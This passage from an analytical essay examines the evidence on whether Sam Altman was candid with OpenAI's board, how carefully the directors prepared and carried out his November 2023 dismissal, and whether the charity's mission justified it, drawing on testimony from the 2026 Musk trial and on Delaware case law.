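Altman answered this charge more fully than any other. He testified that he never received money from the fund and was its general partner only temporarily. He said that he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and that making anyone else general partner would have had adverse tax consequences. He added that he recused himself from transactions involving companies in which he had an interest.

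This may well be true, and it weakens any suggestion that he was enriching himself, but it does not explain why the directors learned of his role only after D'Angelo's dinner. An interest in the fund is different from an interest in OpenAI, so he may still have met the definition of independence that Toner gave. But his legal control of a fund that used OpenAI's name and staff is material under the test in *Haley*, because directors deciding whether to treat a colleague as independent would want to know about it.

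The basic facts are firm. Toner took part in the email exchange, the emails are documentary evidence, and Altman admits that he held the position. It is less certain how much weight the board gave to the fund. In their live summary of the testimony, Lopatto and Field call it the primary reason for the dismissal, but Toner herself said there was no single cause. The fund is not among the six incidents McCauley confirmed.

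Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. When Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, cross-examined him at the trial, Altman confirmed that he held an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he once ran, as Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports. The Senate testimony affects how far to trust Altman as a witness. But none of the four directors has cited it in their published testimony as a reason for the dismissal, so it adds little to the case they had in November 2023.

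### What he said about safety reviews

Three of McCauley's six incidents involved OpenAI's deployment safety board, a committee that reviewed new models before release. The committee appears in some of the testimony as the joint safety board, because OpenAI shared it with Microsoft. The three incidents differ a good deal in strength as evidence.

She agreed that the directors' decision considered Altman's representation that the committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. If he told the directors this and it was false, it would be the clearest failure of candor on the list, because it would be a checkable statement about safety made to the people responsible for overseeing it. But the published exchange does not specify which enhancements lacked approval, how the directors found out, or exactly what Altman told them. The committee's records could settle the matter.

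McCauley also agreed that Altman had failed to disclose a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the committee's review. As a director, she could say firsthand that he had not told her. Her answer does not establish whether he knew of the test in time to report it. If he did not, his failure to report it would not show a lack of candor.

The best-documented of the three involves GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the committee. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No." Peters reports that she had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel in 2021, and found that his account did not match Altman's. As a precaution, she had the committee review the model anyway.

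Murati took part in both conversations, so this is direct evidence of what each man told her. It is weaker evidence that Altman lied, because whether he lied depends on what Kwon had told him and how he understood it. Murati called the difference "misalignment". A busy executive could easily turn a lawyer's "probably not required" into "legal says we don't need it". Kwon's account of his conversation with Altman would be the best evidence of whether that happened here.

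The directors' knowledge was secondhand. McCauley said they "saw screenshots to that effect", and Sutskever testified that the screenshots in that part of his memo all came from Murati. He did not know whether the model had gone through the committee or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. Murati's testimony, Sutskever's memo and McCauley's recollection all rest on Murati, so they are not independent evidence of a lie.

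Molo's hypothetical went further than Murati's evidence. He asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer replied that a board could not tolerate such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was right about the hypothetical, but according to Murati's evidence the review took place. On her account, Altman made a false or careless statement to a senior colleague that could have led OpenAI to skip a review. Such a statement would alarm a board responsible for safety, even though Altman did not make it to the board.

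### Who should sit on the board

Several of the disputes were about the board's membership. In October 2023 Toner co-published a research paper that treated the safety practices of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, more favorably than OpenAI's. She said on the 2024 podcast that the paper enraged Altman and that he "started lying to other board members" to push her out (Fortune, 2024). Her account was unsworn and described conversations she had not taken part in.

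The sworn evidence is narrower but stronger. Altman allegedly told Sutskever that McCauley, another director, thought Toner should resign. McCauley denied having said so, and she confirmed in her deposition that Altman had misrepresented her as saying that Toner should obviously leave the board.

McCauley is the best witness to what she said, but the evidence of what Altman told Sutskever is weaker. In the published part of his deposition, Sutskever recalled discussing Toner's possible departure with Altman but not the specifics. Altman may also have heard McCauley criticize the paper and taken her criticism as support for removing Toner. He told the jury that he felt badly about "misunderstandings" with the board, and this could have been one of them.

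If McCauley is right, the charge is very serious, because falsely reporting that she had turned against Toner could have helped Altman expel Toner or press her to resign. Altman was entitled to want Toner gone, and Sutskever himself thought the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. But a chief executive who misreports one director's views to another interferes with the body that supervises him. The incident was only weeks old when the board acted, and the directors could check Altman's statement against what McCauley knew.

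Toner testified about an earlier attempt to get D'Angelo to leave the board. D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a product called Poe that ran on language models from OpenAI and its competitors. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and suggested he leave. This surprised Toner, because the directors had already agreed that a conflict would be disqualifying if a director was closely involved with a company training its own competing models, which Quora was not doing. Brockman then gave a different reason, that D'Angelo's being both a customer and a director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI.

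Toner phoned Altman, who agreed to raise those problems with D'Angelo. She later heard that he had not tried to solve them and that, if he had talked to D'Angelo at all, he had complained only that Poe used Anthropic's models. The emails should establish the first half of this story, and Toner heard Altman's promise herself. She heard the rest secondhand, presumably from D'Angelo, and was unsure of it.

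Two other complaints are evidence of friction over oversight but not of a lack of candor. Altman resisted adding an AI safety expert to the board and preferred candidates from commercial startups. Toner agreed that this amounted to dragging his feet, but he was entitled to disagree about candidates. He also proposed a campaign donation of several hundred thousand dollars to Hurd, whom he expected to return to the board. Toner saw this as "total disregard for the board's independence". But Altman told the directors about it and dropped it when Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected, so oversight worked roughly as it should.

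Because of these disputes, Altman's defenders could also argue that Toner and D'Angelo, who had both faced attempts to remove them, dismissed him to protect their seats and used candor as a pretext. However, they were only two of the four directors who removed him, which would not normally be enough to overcome the business judgment rule. No testimony shows that McCauley faced a similar threat, and Sutskever had once supported Toner's removal, so he is unlikely to have joined a plan to protect her seat.

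### Executives set against each other

Murati described Altman as saying "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Asked whether she had found Altman candid with her by the fall of 2023, she answered, "Not always." She agreed that he had undermined her and pitted executives against one another, according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026).

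In a document dated 30 September 2022, more than a year before the dismissal, she objected to constant panic and changing priorities. The document, apparently shared with Altman, also asked him to bring concerns to her directly so that she would not hear them from others. It is therefore unlikely that she invented her grievances after the dismissal. The document is also consistent with her testimony that her criticism was "completely management related", and she wanted Altman to remain chief executive.

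Sutskever testified from firsthand experience that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever said he considered this lying. Altman may have been lying, or he may have been avoiding conflict by trying to satisfy each person. Murati also criticized him for this, saying that he told people what they wanted to hear and put off controversial decisions.

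Whether a chief executive means to deceive people matters less to the board than it first appears, because one who tells people what they want to hear will probably do the same with directors. McCauley went much further, testifying to "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit" at OpenAI, in which employees copied Altman. She was partly describing what the board had heard from others, and Altman denied the charge.

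### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever wrote his memo at the request of the outside directors, which most likely came from D'Angelo. He had already told all three what he thought, and they asked whether he had screenshots to support it. The memo ran to 52 pages. On the first page, Sutskever wrote that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo by a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak.

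The parts of Sutskever's memo that lawyers discussed at his deposition are mostly about internal company matters. One section dealt with Altman's alleged lie to Murati about Kwon's opinion. Others covered the Pachocki episode, "Pitting People Against Each Other" and "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". Sutskever included texts between Altman and Brockman and a copy of Murati's review of Altman. Little of the material examined that day concerned what Altman had told the directors.

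Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots, and Sutskever also relied on her for many of the stories. He wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. His source was Murati, who was repeating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Lightcap's source does not appear in the published testimony, so the claim was at least thirdhand by the time it reached the board. Sutskever also wrote that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman, again because Murati told him so. He fully believed her and did not check either story with the men concerned. He also did not know of any director who spoke to the other people he had named as possible witnesses.

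Some of Sutskever's examples are weak even if they are accurate. Under the heading about pitting people against each other, he faulted Altman for taking no firm position when Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever testified that Altman should have rejected those conditions outright. This complaint is about indecision, and the events were several years old.

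Sutskever had a personal stake in the Pachocki episode because he believed Altman had undermined him in it. But he also had a great deal to lose by attacking Altman. Heath reports that his vested OpenAI shares were worth about $4 billion, according to texts in the court file. In 2025 he still had a financial interest in the company and thought it was probably paying his lawyers, yet he confirmed under oath that the opening charge had been his view. He stood by the memo again before the jury. He had changed his mind about method, however. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that a secondhand report was an invitation to investigate further.

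Some press accounts describe a dossier of about 70 pages. This figure most likely combines the memo on Altman with the one on Brockman. The numbers would match if the Brockman memo was about 18 pages long, but its length is not public. Sutskever's lawyers had a copy in October 2025 but had not given it to Musk's side, and the two sides argued at the deposition about whether anyone had asked for it. The 70 pages could also include attachments that the 52-page count leaves out.

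Isaac (2024) reported that Murati had approached the board herself, separately from the memo, in the weeks before the dismissal, and Toner testified that the concerns of Murati and Sutskever had materially advanced the directors' own. Because the directors heard some of this from the person with direct knowledge, their reliance on the memo is more defensible than Sutskever's answers alone would suggest.

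### Altman's replies under oath

Altman took the stand on 12 May 2026. According to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*, Molo began the cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman said he believed so. Asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he was sure there had been some time in his life when he had not. He denied telling lies to advance his business interests, and when Molo asked whether he had misled people he did business with, he answered, "I do not think so."

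Molo then named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, who had all testified that Altman lied to or misled them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He would not concede that the board had dismissed him for lying. He said there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust", but that he was "not trying to deceive the board" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

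These replies are general, but it would be wrong to treat Altman's silence on a particular incident as an admission. Musk's lawsuit was about the charity's turn toward profit, so OpenAI's lawyers had little reason to disprove to the jury a claim about a safety committee. The judge also told Molo to move on after more than ten minutes about people who had called Altman a liar. Altman also testified that when the board dismissed him, it would not tell him what he had been less than candid about. He never had the chance to give a detailed answer while the events were fresh.

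Altman's defense is mostly about intent, which the board did not mention in its announcement. If a chief executive keeps giving directors false impressions, even by accident, they cannot supervise him. Altman came close to conceding this with his phrase "a breakdown of trust". His better argument is that the misunderstandings ran both ways, and that directors might have received satisfactory answers if they had asked him about each incident.

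Toner replied on the podcast that the directors had heard such answers for years. She said Altman could always produce an innocent-sounding explanation, but all four directors eventually found that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". This is a believable account of how trust is gradually lost, but it is hard for outsiders to test because each reasonable-sounding explanation is treated as further evidence of the pattern.

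### How well each allegation stands up

| Allegation | Sworn evidence | Basis | Altman's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board not told of ChatGPT's launch | Toner, McCauley, Zilis | Direct knowledge | Nothing specific reported |
| Role in Startup Fund undisclosed | Toner | Emails and direct knowledge | Admits a temporary role, denies receiving money |
| GPT-4 enhancements described as approved | McCauley | Unclear how she knew | Nothing specific reported |
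| India test undisclosed | McCauley | Direct knowledge that he did not tell her | Nothing specific reported |
| Lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo | Murati, McCauley | Direct for Murati; screenshots for the directors | General denial |
| McCauley's view of Toner misreported | McCauley | Direct on what she had said | "Misunderstandings" |
| Executives set against each other | Murati, Sutskever | Direct on their own dealings, otherwise hearsay | General denial |
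| Y Combinator pushed him out for similar conduct | Sutskever, on his source only | Hearsay | General denial |

The first two allegations are the hardest to dispute, and both are omissions. The outside directors did not know about the launch, and Altman did hold the position in the fund. People can argue about how much either should have mattered, but a director who learned of both by accident could reasonably wonder what else Altman had not mentioned.

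The claims that Altman said something false remain contested. McCauley's evidence about Toner is the most damaging to him, because it is sworn, largely direct and about the board itself. Murati's testimony on GPT-4 Turbo establishes a discrepancy but not its cause. The claim about the GPT-4 enhancements could turn out to be the strongest, or a confusion over paperwork.

A case built from many small incidents is convincing only if they come from different people who did not influence one another, because anyone who collects a chief executive's worst moments over several years can make that executive look bad. Sutskever said he wanted to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces", but his memo is weak evidence by this test because so much of it came from Murati. The incidents involving the board are stronger evidence, since Toner, McCauley and Zilis had seen some of them for themselves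 before Sutskever wrote anything.

Legally, the directors needed only an honest belief, with a rational basis, in the reason they gave, and that evidence is enough to support one. It would not prove that Altman set out to deceive them.

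## How carefully the board prepared and carried out the decision

The four directors examined whether they could trust Altman much more carefully than they planned for what would happen once they dismissed him. They spent weeks on the question of trust, drawing on a long memo, their own experience and lawyers, though they apparently never spoke to several people who could have confirmed or contradicted the memo. In planning for the aftermath, they misjudged the staff, Microsoft and the executive they chose to take over. A court would probably not call any of this gross negligence, but the planning is harder to defend than the inquiry.

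### What counts as an informed decision

The duty of care requires directors to consider the material facts reasonably available to them before they decide. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about Disney, the Delaware Supreme Court said that a board need not consider facts that are immaterial or beyond its reasonable reach.

The directors in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* had far more business experience than OpenAI's board and still failed this test. Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, had negotiated its sale at almost 50% above the market price. He called a Saturday board meeting on one day's notice, and most of the directors arrived without knowing its purpose. None of them read the merger agreement. They did not know that Van Gorkom had suggested the price himself, and nobody asked how he had reached it. The buyer wanted an answer by the next evening,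 and the directors approved the sale after two hours.

The directors argued that section 141(e) protected them because they had relied on their officers. The court replied that the section protects "good faith, not blind, reliance", and that the directors should have questioned such a thin presentation. The section also covers reliance on outside advisers whom the company chose with reasonable care, and the directors said a lawyer had told them that the law did not require an outside valuation. The court agreed with the lawyer but thought the advice useless to directors who did not know what their company was worth.

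Delaware courts have seldom gone as far since. When Disney hired Michael Ovitz as president and dismissed him 14 months later with severance of about $130 million, the directors' preparation fell well short of best practice, but the Delaware Supreme Court found no breach in 2006. A reviewer should therefore compare the OpenAI board's preparation with that of Trans Union's board, not with best practice.

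### The weeks before the vote

The board's preparation was shorter than Sutskever's testimony suggests. He told the jury that he spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman for the board, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), but he collected the screenshots for his memo at the outside directors' request.

The Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* reports Toner's testimony that Sutskever's decision to confide in her was a starting point for the dismissal. On the May 2024 podcast, she said the board had serious conversations with two executives in October 2023. The four directors signed their decision on 16 November, so their joint inquiry lasted a few weeks, probably no more than seven.

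Before removing Altman, the outside directors received two memos from Sutskever and heard from Murati, and they could draw on their own dealings with Altman. Sutskever sent the memos by disappearing email, which helped keep them secret, but directors usually want to keep such documents because they may later have to show what they read.

The inquiry fell short on interviews. In his memo, Sutskever suggested that the directors talk to Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder of the research staff, and he named the product executive Peter Welinder as a witness. Diane Yoon, who ran human resources, had sat in on meetings between Murati and Altman. Sutskever did not speak to Yoon, or to Kwon about the disputed legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo. He did not know whether anyone had contacted McGrew or Ryder. He recalled no discussion among the directors about doing so, and when OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked him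 why not, he answered that it hadn't occurred to him.

D'Angelo, Toner or McCauley may have called someone without telling Sutskever, but that is unlikely in a group of four working in secret. Sutskever's answer hurts the directors because courts defer to decisions that directors actually made. A judge would respect a decision not to call Kwon if the four had discussed it and concluded that he might alert Altman, even if they were wrong, but would find it harder to defer to them if they never thought of calling him.

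The missing interviews matter less because the case did not rest entirely on the memo. Toner and McCauley knew from their own experience, without asking Kwon or Yoon, how they had learned of ChatGPT's launch, and McCauley knew whether she had wanted Toner off the board. The Trans Union directors had no comparable firsthand knowledge with which to check what their chief executive told them.

| | Trans Union, 1980 | OpenAI, 2023 |
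|---|---|---|
| Time | Two hours | A few weeks |
| What the directors read | Nothing of substance | Two memos, screenshots and their own emails |
| Main source | The chief executive, whom nobody questioned closely | Murati, whose account apparently nobody checked |
| Directors' own knowledge | None of how he had set the price | Direct experience of several incidents |
| Outside deadline | The next evening | None known |

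Eddy also asked Sutskever to assess the process. Sutskever called it "rushed" and said this was because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". His opinion carries weight because he voted for the dismissal and was criticizing himself along with the others. But his answer was short and came two years later, and he regretted the result and still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

Lawyers writing in LegalTech News soon after the events noted that the board had no members with deep experience of governing companies or even nonprofits, although D'Angelo ran Quora and had been Facebook's chief technology officer. Inexperience is no defense, because the duty of care is the same for new directors as for experienced ones, and a board that knows it is inexperienced has more reason to pay for advice.

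### Whether to hear Altman first

The directors kept their plans from Altman because they believed he would stop them. Toner said on the podcast that Altman would have done everything in his power to undermine the board if he had suspected anything, so they told almost nobody in advance except their legal team. Their fear was reasonable, given the earlier disputes over board seats and the fact that their majority required all four votes.

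Altman learned of his dismissal after the board had decided on it. According to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article that draws on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, he was in a Las Vegas hotel, about to go to a Formula One race. He joined a video call, and Sutskever told him that he was fired and that the announcement was imminent. Altman asked how he could help. When he testified, he criticized the board's handling of his removal, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

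Delaware law does not entitle an officer who serves at the board's pleasure to a hearing. The argument for hearing Altman anyway is that he was best placed to explain the discrepancies, and some of them, such as the one over GPT-4 Turbo, may have had innocent explanations. By then, however, the directors no longer believed what he told them.

The directors could have questioned Altman without holding a formal hearing. D'Angelo had earlier asked about the Startup Fund by email, and the answers became some of the board's best evidence. The directors could have asked in the same routine way which GPT-4 enhancements the safety board had approved, and when. They would then have had Altman's answers in writing and could have compared them with the committee's records. Chief executives expect such questions, so asking them need not have revealed that his job was at stake.

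### Whether to investigate or put him on leave

A board with serious but untested allegations against a chief executive commonly hires an outside law firm to investigate and puts the executive on leave until the firm reports. The new board's reviewers later faulted the previous board for acting without a full inquiry.

The four directors had a good reason to prepare the removal in secret. If they had investigated openly, Altman and Brockman would still have been directors, entitled to notice of meetings and able to try to win Sutskever over while the lawyers worked. An investigation could have taken months, and the outside directors might have lost their majority in that time.

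But the members' power to expel directors would have solved most of these problems. The four could have removed Altman and Brockman from the board on the same day, with the same signatures, and then suspended Altman on full pay instead of dismissing him. They would have kept control and the advantage of surprise. Outside lawyers could then have interviewed Kwon, Yoon and the others without needing to keep the matter secret, and Altman would have had a chance to answer. If the allegations had not held up, the board could have brought him back without appearing to give in.

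Suspending Altman might have failed too. Staff who revolted against his dismissal might well have revolted against a suspension, and he could have left for Microsoft either way. But the directors could at least have said truthfully that they had not finished looking into the matter, which would have been easier to defend to employees than a dismissal without published reasons.

### Whether to warn Microsoft and the staff

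Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he did not know about the dismissal in advance and was "pretty surprised, to say the least". He thought a director should have contacted him beforehand because he led OpenAI's largest investor and strategic partner. He could not get clear reasons from the directors, and he called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Nadella was not a neutral witness, since Microsoft had put $13 billion into the business and was a defendant in Musk's lawsuit.

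The board did not need Microsoft's permission, and asking for it would have given an investor a say that the charity's structure was designed to deny. It would also have risked a leak, since Nadella worked closely with Altman. The stronger objection is that OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power, so Microsoft's likely reaction was a material fact about the charity's main asset. LegalTech News reports that Microsoft heard minutes before the public did. The directors could have kept the decision secret until then and still had someone ready to explain it to Nadella, promise that the partnership would continue and ask for a few days' patience.

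The directors misjudged the employees more badly. Sutskever testified that he had "not expected them to feel strongly either way" about the dismissal. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave.

The directors could have foreseen some of this. OpenAI was about to let employees sell shares to investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the business at $86 billion. For many employees the sale was a rare chance to get cash for their shares, and the dismissal put it at risk. The directors either knew about the sale or could easily have learned of it. Although they owed their duty to the charity and not to the employees' financial interests, the charity's business depended largely on those employees.

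The directors acted in secret because they thought Altman had enough influence to defeat an inquiry into his conduct. That reason also counts against them, because they had reason to expect that he would use the same influence after a dismissal, when he would have had nothing to lose. On the evidence so far, they hardly planned for that, although they planned carefully for what he might do before the vote.

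In the four directors' defense, nearly unanimous employee revolts are very rare. Boards dismiss popular founders fairly often, and employees usually grumble and stay. Microsoft's offer to hire anyone who left meant that employees could threaten to resign with little risk to themselves. The directors would have needed unusual foresight to predict that offer, but much less to expect serious trouble and prepare for it.

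### Whether Murati would support them

Brockman wrote on the day of the dismissal that Murati had learned of it the night before. She agreed to serve as interim chief executive, and by Sunday she was working to bring Altman back.

In Keach Hagey's account, the directors had counted on Murati to calm the staff while they looked for a permanent chief executive. They had some basis for trusting her, since she had given them much of their evidence.

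The directors seem to have mistaken Murati's criticism of Altman for a wish to see him go. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) reports that she told a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that she had acted quickly once she realized the decision could be catastrophic and OpenAI might fall apart. According to the same article, Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which side would prevail without realizing that the outcome depended on her.

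Toner's remark may be fair to Murati, but it is awkward for the board. If the outcome depended so heavily on one executive, the directors needed to know before they signed whether she would defend the decision to a hostile staff meeting. One evening's notice gave her too little time to think about it and gave them too little time to find someone else if she hesitated. Asking her weeks earlier would have carried some risk, but she was probably the safest to consult of all the people they left out, because she already knew what was in much of the memo and had kept that to herself.

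They also had no second candidate ready. Shear took over on the third day, from outside the company, in the middle of the crisis.

### How much to say in public

In its short announcement, the board said that Altman's departure followed "a deliberative review process". LegalTech News interprets this phrase as an attempt to show that the board had met its duty of care. The phrase is accurate if it means several weeks of private discussion, but it suggests a more formal process than the evidence supports.

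Boards have sound reasons to say little when they dismiss someone. A detailed accusation can lead to a defamation suit, especially if part of it is secondhand. Hagey reports that OpenAI's directors also felt unable to reveal Murati as the source of some of their most detailed evidence, and so they could not answer the employees she was now leading against them.

However, the board's announcement was not cautious. It said Altman was "not consistently candid," a serious charge that led people to ask what he had lied about. The directors then refused to say, even to Altman and Nadella, so the accusation damaged Altman's reputation without giving anyone a reason to side with the board. A blander announcement that the board had lost confidence in its chief executive would have invited less speculation. A fuller one could have described incidents that the directors knew about firsthand rather than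 through Murati, such as the ChatGPT launch and the Startup Fund.

The board announced the dismissal on a Friday afternoon, which companies often do to limit coverage. But it was a quiet news day before a holiday week, as LegalTech News points out, and the dismissal had little competition for coverage. The board gave no explanation, so Altman and his allies gave their own on social media. In Hagey's account, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes, the central failure was also that the directors had come to distrust Altman but did not persuade the executives and employees that he should go.

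### What their lawyers told them

The accusation at the 2026 trial that the board had followed bad legal advice seems to come from the former directors' own testimony. AIChief's *Still Watching Tasha McCauley's Deposition?*, a summary of The Verge's live coverage, says that McCauley's and Toner's testimony gave the impression that the board had poor legal guidance. It also leaves open whether the board had consulted lawyers about the dismissal at all. Toner mentioned "our legal team" on the podcast, which suggests that it had, although she was not under oath.

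The public record does not establish what the lawyers advised. The former directors may be unable to disclose it, because the privilege that keeps legal advice confidential belongs to the corporation, and its present leaders control that privilege. Two kinds of advice would fit the events, though this is guesswork. A lawyer could have told the four directors to sign written consents and tell nobody, because only that route required no warning to Altman. A lawyer could also have told them to give no details after the announcement, for fear of a lawsuit. Either would be legally defensible but disastrous if the directors took it for a complete plan. The lawyers may also have given different advice, or good advice that the directors ignored.

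If the four directors relied on legal advice that turned out to be wrong, Section 141(e) could still protect them, but only on matters within the lawyer's expertise. Those matters would include whether six directors had to sign a document, but not whether 700 people would threaten to resign. Even correct legal advice does not make up for facts that a board never gathered, as the Trans Union directors learned.

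The specialists whom Atkins interviewed thought poor governance was a more likely cause than poor counsel. Mark Franco, a partner at the law firm Rimon whom Law360 interviewed about the dispute, said that nonprofit boards have broad discretion over their executives but should support their decisions with due diligence and internal policies, according to Rimon (2026). He also recommended clear employment agreements. This advice is sensible for a board with a year to prepare, but it would have been less useful to the four directors in October 2023, because the chief executive whose conduct worried them would have helped write the policies.

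In *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the lawyers Michael Peregrine and Robert Louthian and the governance scholar Charles Elson are more sympathetic to the board's reasons. They write that serious doubts about a chief executive's candor could justify dismissal, however valuable the executive. They also suspect that several groups around OpenAI never fully understood how much authority the nonprofit's board had. The outside directors could have spent years addressing this by meeting staff regularly and explaining the board's role. Most employees presumably knew Altman well and the outside directors hardly at all, which an announcement could not quickly change.

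LegalTech News gives the most practical advice, which is to bring in people who have managed many such crises. Experienced lawyers, bankers and public relations advisers could have asked the four directors what they would do if the staff threatened to leave or Microsoft took Altman's side. LegalTech News inferred from the chaos that any consultation before the dismissal was "cursory at best". Toner's later remark shows that lawyers were involved, but she mentioned no other advisers.

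### A careless decision or a sound one badly carried out

The evidence better supports the view that the directors made a defensible decision but carried it out badly. They spent weeks on the decision, read a good deal, talked to two senior executives and had firsthand knowledge of the most important incidents. They should have checked more of what Murati told them, but failing to do so was ordinary carelessness at worst.

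Preparing the decision and carrying it out are not entirely separate, because the likely reaction of the staff and Microsoft was one of the facts the directors needed in order to decide whether to dismiss Altman at all. If they never considered it, the decision itself was poorly informed, and better public relations would not have fixed that. Most commentators nevertheless treat the revolt as a failure of execution rather than of the decision itself.

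The way the board prepared and carried out the decision is the best argument for gross negligence, but that argument probably still fails. The four directors considered what would follow, since they chose an interim chief executive and expected the staff to accept the change. They were badly wrong about the staff, but Delaware's standard requires something close to indifference, which they did not show. Emails or notes showing that they had discussed a staff revolt and judged it unlikely would make their position fairly safe. The most damaging evidence would be that someone, perhaps one of their own lawyers, had warned them of a revolt and they had not wanted to listen.

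## Whether the charity's mission called for the dismissal

OpenAI's charitable purpose permitted the four directors to dismiss Altman but did not oblige them to. They could reasonably argue that a board cannot keep a business faithful to its mission if it cannot believe the chief executive. But that argument is about supervision, and it supports milder measures equally well. Critics can cite the same purpose clause against the dismissal just as reasonably, because the dismissal endangered the research, staff and money OpenAI hoped to use to influence how AGI turned out.

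### How the duty of obedience applies

The duty of obedience usually comes up when a board wants to abandon its charity's original purpose. In *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hospital v. Spitzer* (1999), a New York court refused to let the board of a specialist hospital sell its buildings and spend the money on diagnostic clinics. The court held that directors must be faithful to the organization's purposes and should turn away from its central mission only as a last resort. The decision does not bind Delaware's courts, but the "special duty" that *Oberly v. Kirby* imposes on charity directors serves much the same function.

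The four directors changed who would pursue OpenAI's purpose, not the purpose itself, and the law normally leaves that choice to the board. The duty of obedience would have forbidden the dismissal only if removing Altman clearly threatened the purpose, and would have required it only if keeping him clearly threatened the purpose. Otherwise, the business judgment rule protects a board's decision either to keep or to dismiss its chief executive.

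### What the directors said about the mission

In OpenAI's 17 November announcement, the board gave Altman's lack of candor as its only ground for dismissing him. It mentioned the mission separately, and closed by describing its "fundamental governance responsibility" as advancing the mission and preserving the principles of the Charter. The board did not connect the two, though a reader could, since it also complained that Altman had hindered it in exercising its responsibilities.

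By Sunday evening employees had heard three more explanations, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Sutskever told a staff meeting that the removal was necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity", which some employees took to mean that Altman was moving too fast. Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then told them that the decision was not a response to "malfeasance" or to anything in OpenAI's financial, business, safety or security practices. He attributed it to a breakdown in communication. Shear, the new interim chief executive, wrote on X that the board had not removed Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety".

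Shear's statement is better evidence than Lightcap's. The board had just hired Shear and had presumably told him why the job was open, whereas Lightcap had no part in the decision and was among the executives pressing for a new board that weekend. But Shear's denial was narrow, and the board could still have had a reason connected to the mission. Three of the six incidents that McCauley later confirmed involved safety reviews. Her complaint was about what Altman had told the directors or kept from them, not about whether a model was safe.

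Toner drew the same distinction that December. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that Toner told the Wall Street Journal the dismissal was about trust, not AI safety, but that its goal was to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". She also wrote on X that the decision concerned the board's ability to supervise the company, and that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work".

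By denying this, Toner gave up the simplest mission-based argument for the dismissal, that Altman was taking OpenAI in the wrong direction. Platformer sketched such an argument at the time. Altman was launching a cryptocurrency project, raising a venture fund and seeking billions of dollars for a company that would make AI chips. More chips could speed up AI development everywhere, which conflicts with running a charity meant to be cautious about it. The directors could have cited that conflict, but their published statements and testimony have relied mainly on arguments about supervision.

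McCauley gave the fullest account of why supervision mattered to the mission. Piedmont Exedra reports her testimony that when she joined the board in November 2018, she was "cautiously optimistic" about a nonprofit designed to resist pressure from investors. The design worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed. By 2023, doubts were growing about whether the board had meaningful oversight of the for-profit business, at a time when the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher". Toner said under oath that the pattern that led to the dismissal concerned Altman's honesty and candor and "his resistance of board oversight", as Fortune (2026) reports.

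The two women went further in a May 2024 article for The Economist, writing that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*, their main criticism was that Altman's personality made him the wrong leader for a company with such potential impact. The new board rejected their claims. Both women had lost their seats by the time they wrote the article, and this criticism is much broader than anything the board said in November 2023. They have been consistent from the start on the narrower point about supervision.

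### The argument from purpose, step by step

The directors' statements add up to an argument with four steps, although none of them has set it out this way.

1. The charity exists to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.
2. Its board must therefore judge whether OpenAI's business serves that purpose.
3. The board cannot judge this without reliable information about the business.
4. A chief executive whose information the board cannot trust therefore endangers the purpose, so the board should remove him.

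The 2020 purpose clause supports the starting point. As *Not for Private Gain* puts it, OpenAI is trying to build AGI, "but building AGI is not its mission." No single charity can ensure a good outcome for humanity, so a court would probably read the clause as an instruction to try to bring one about.

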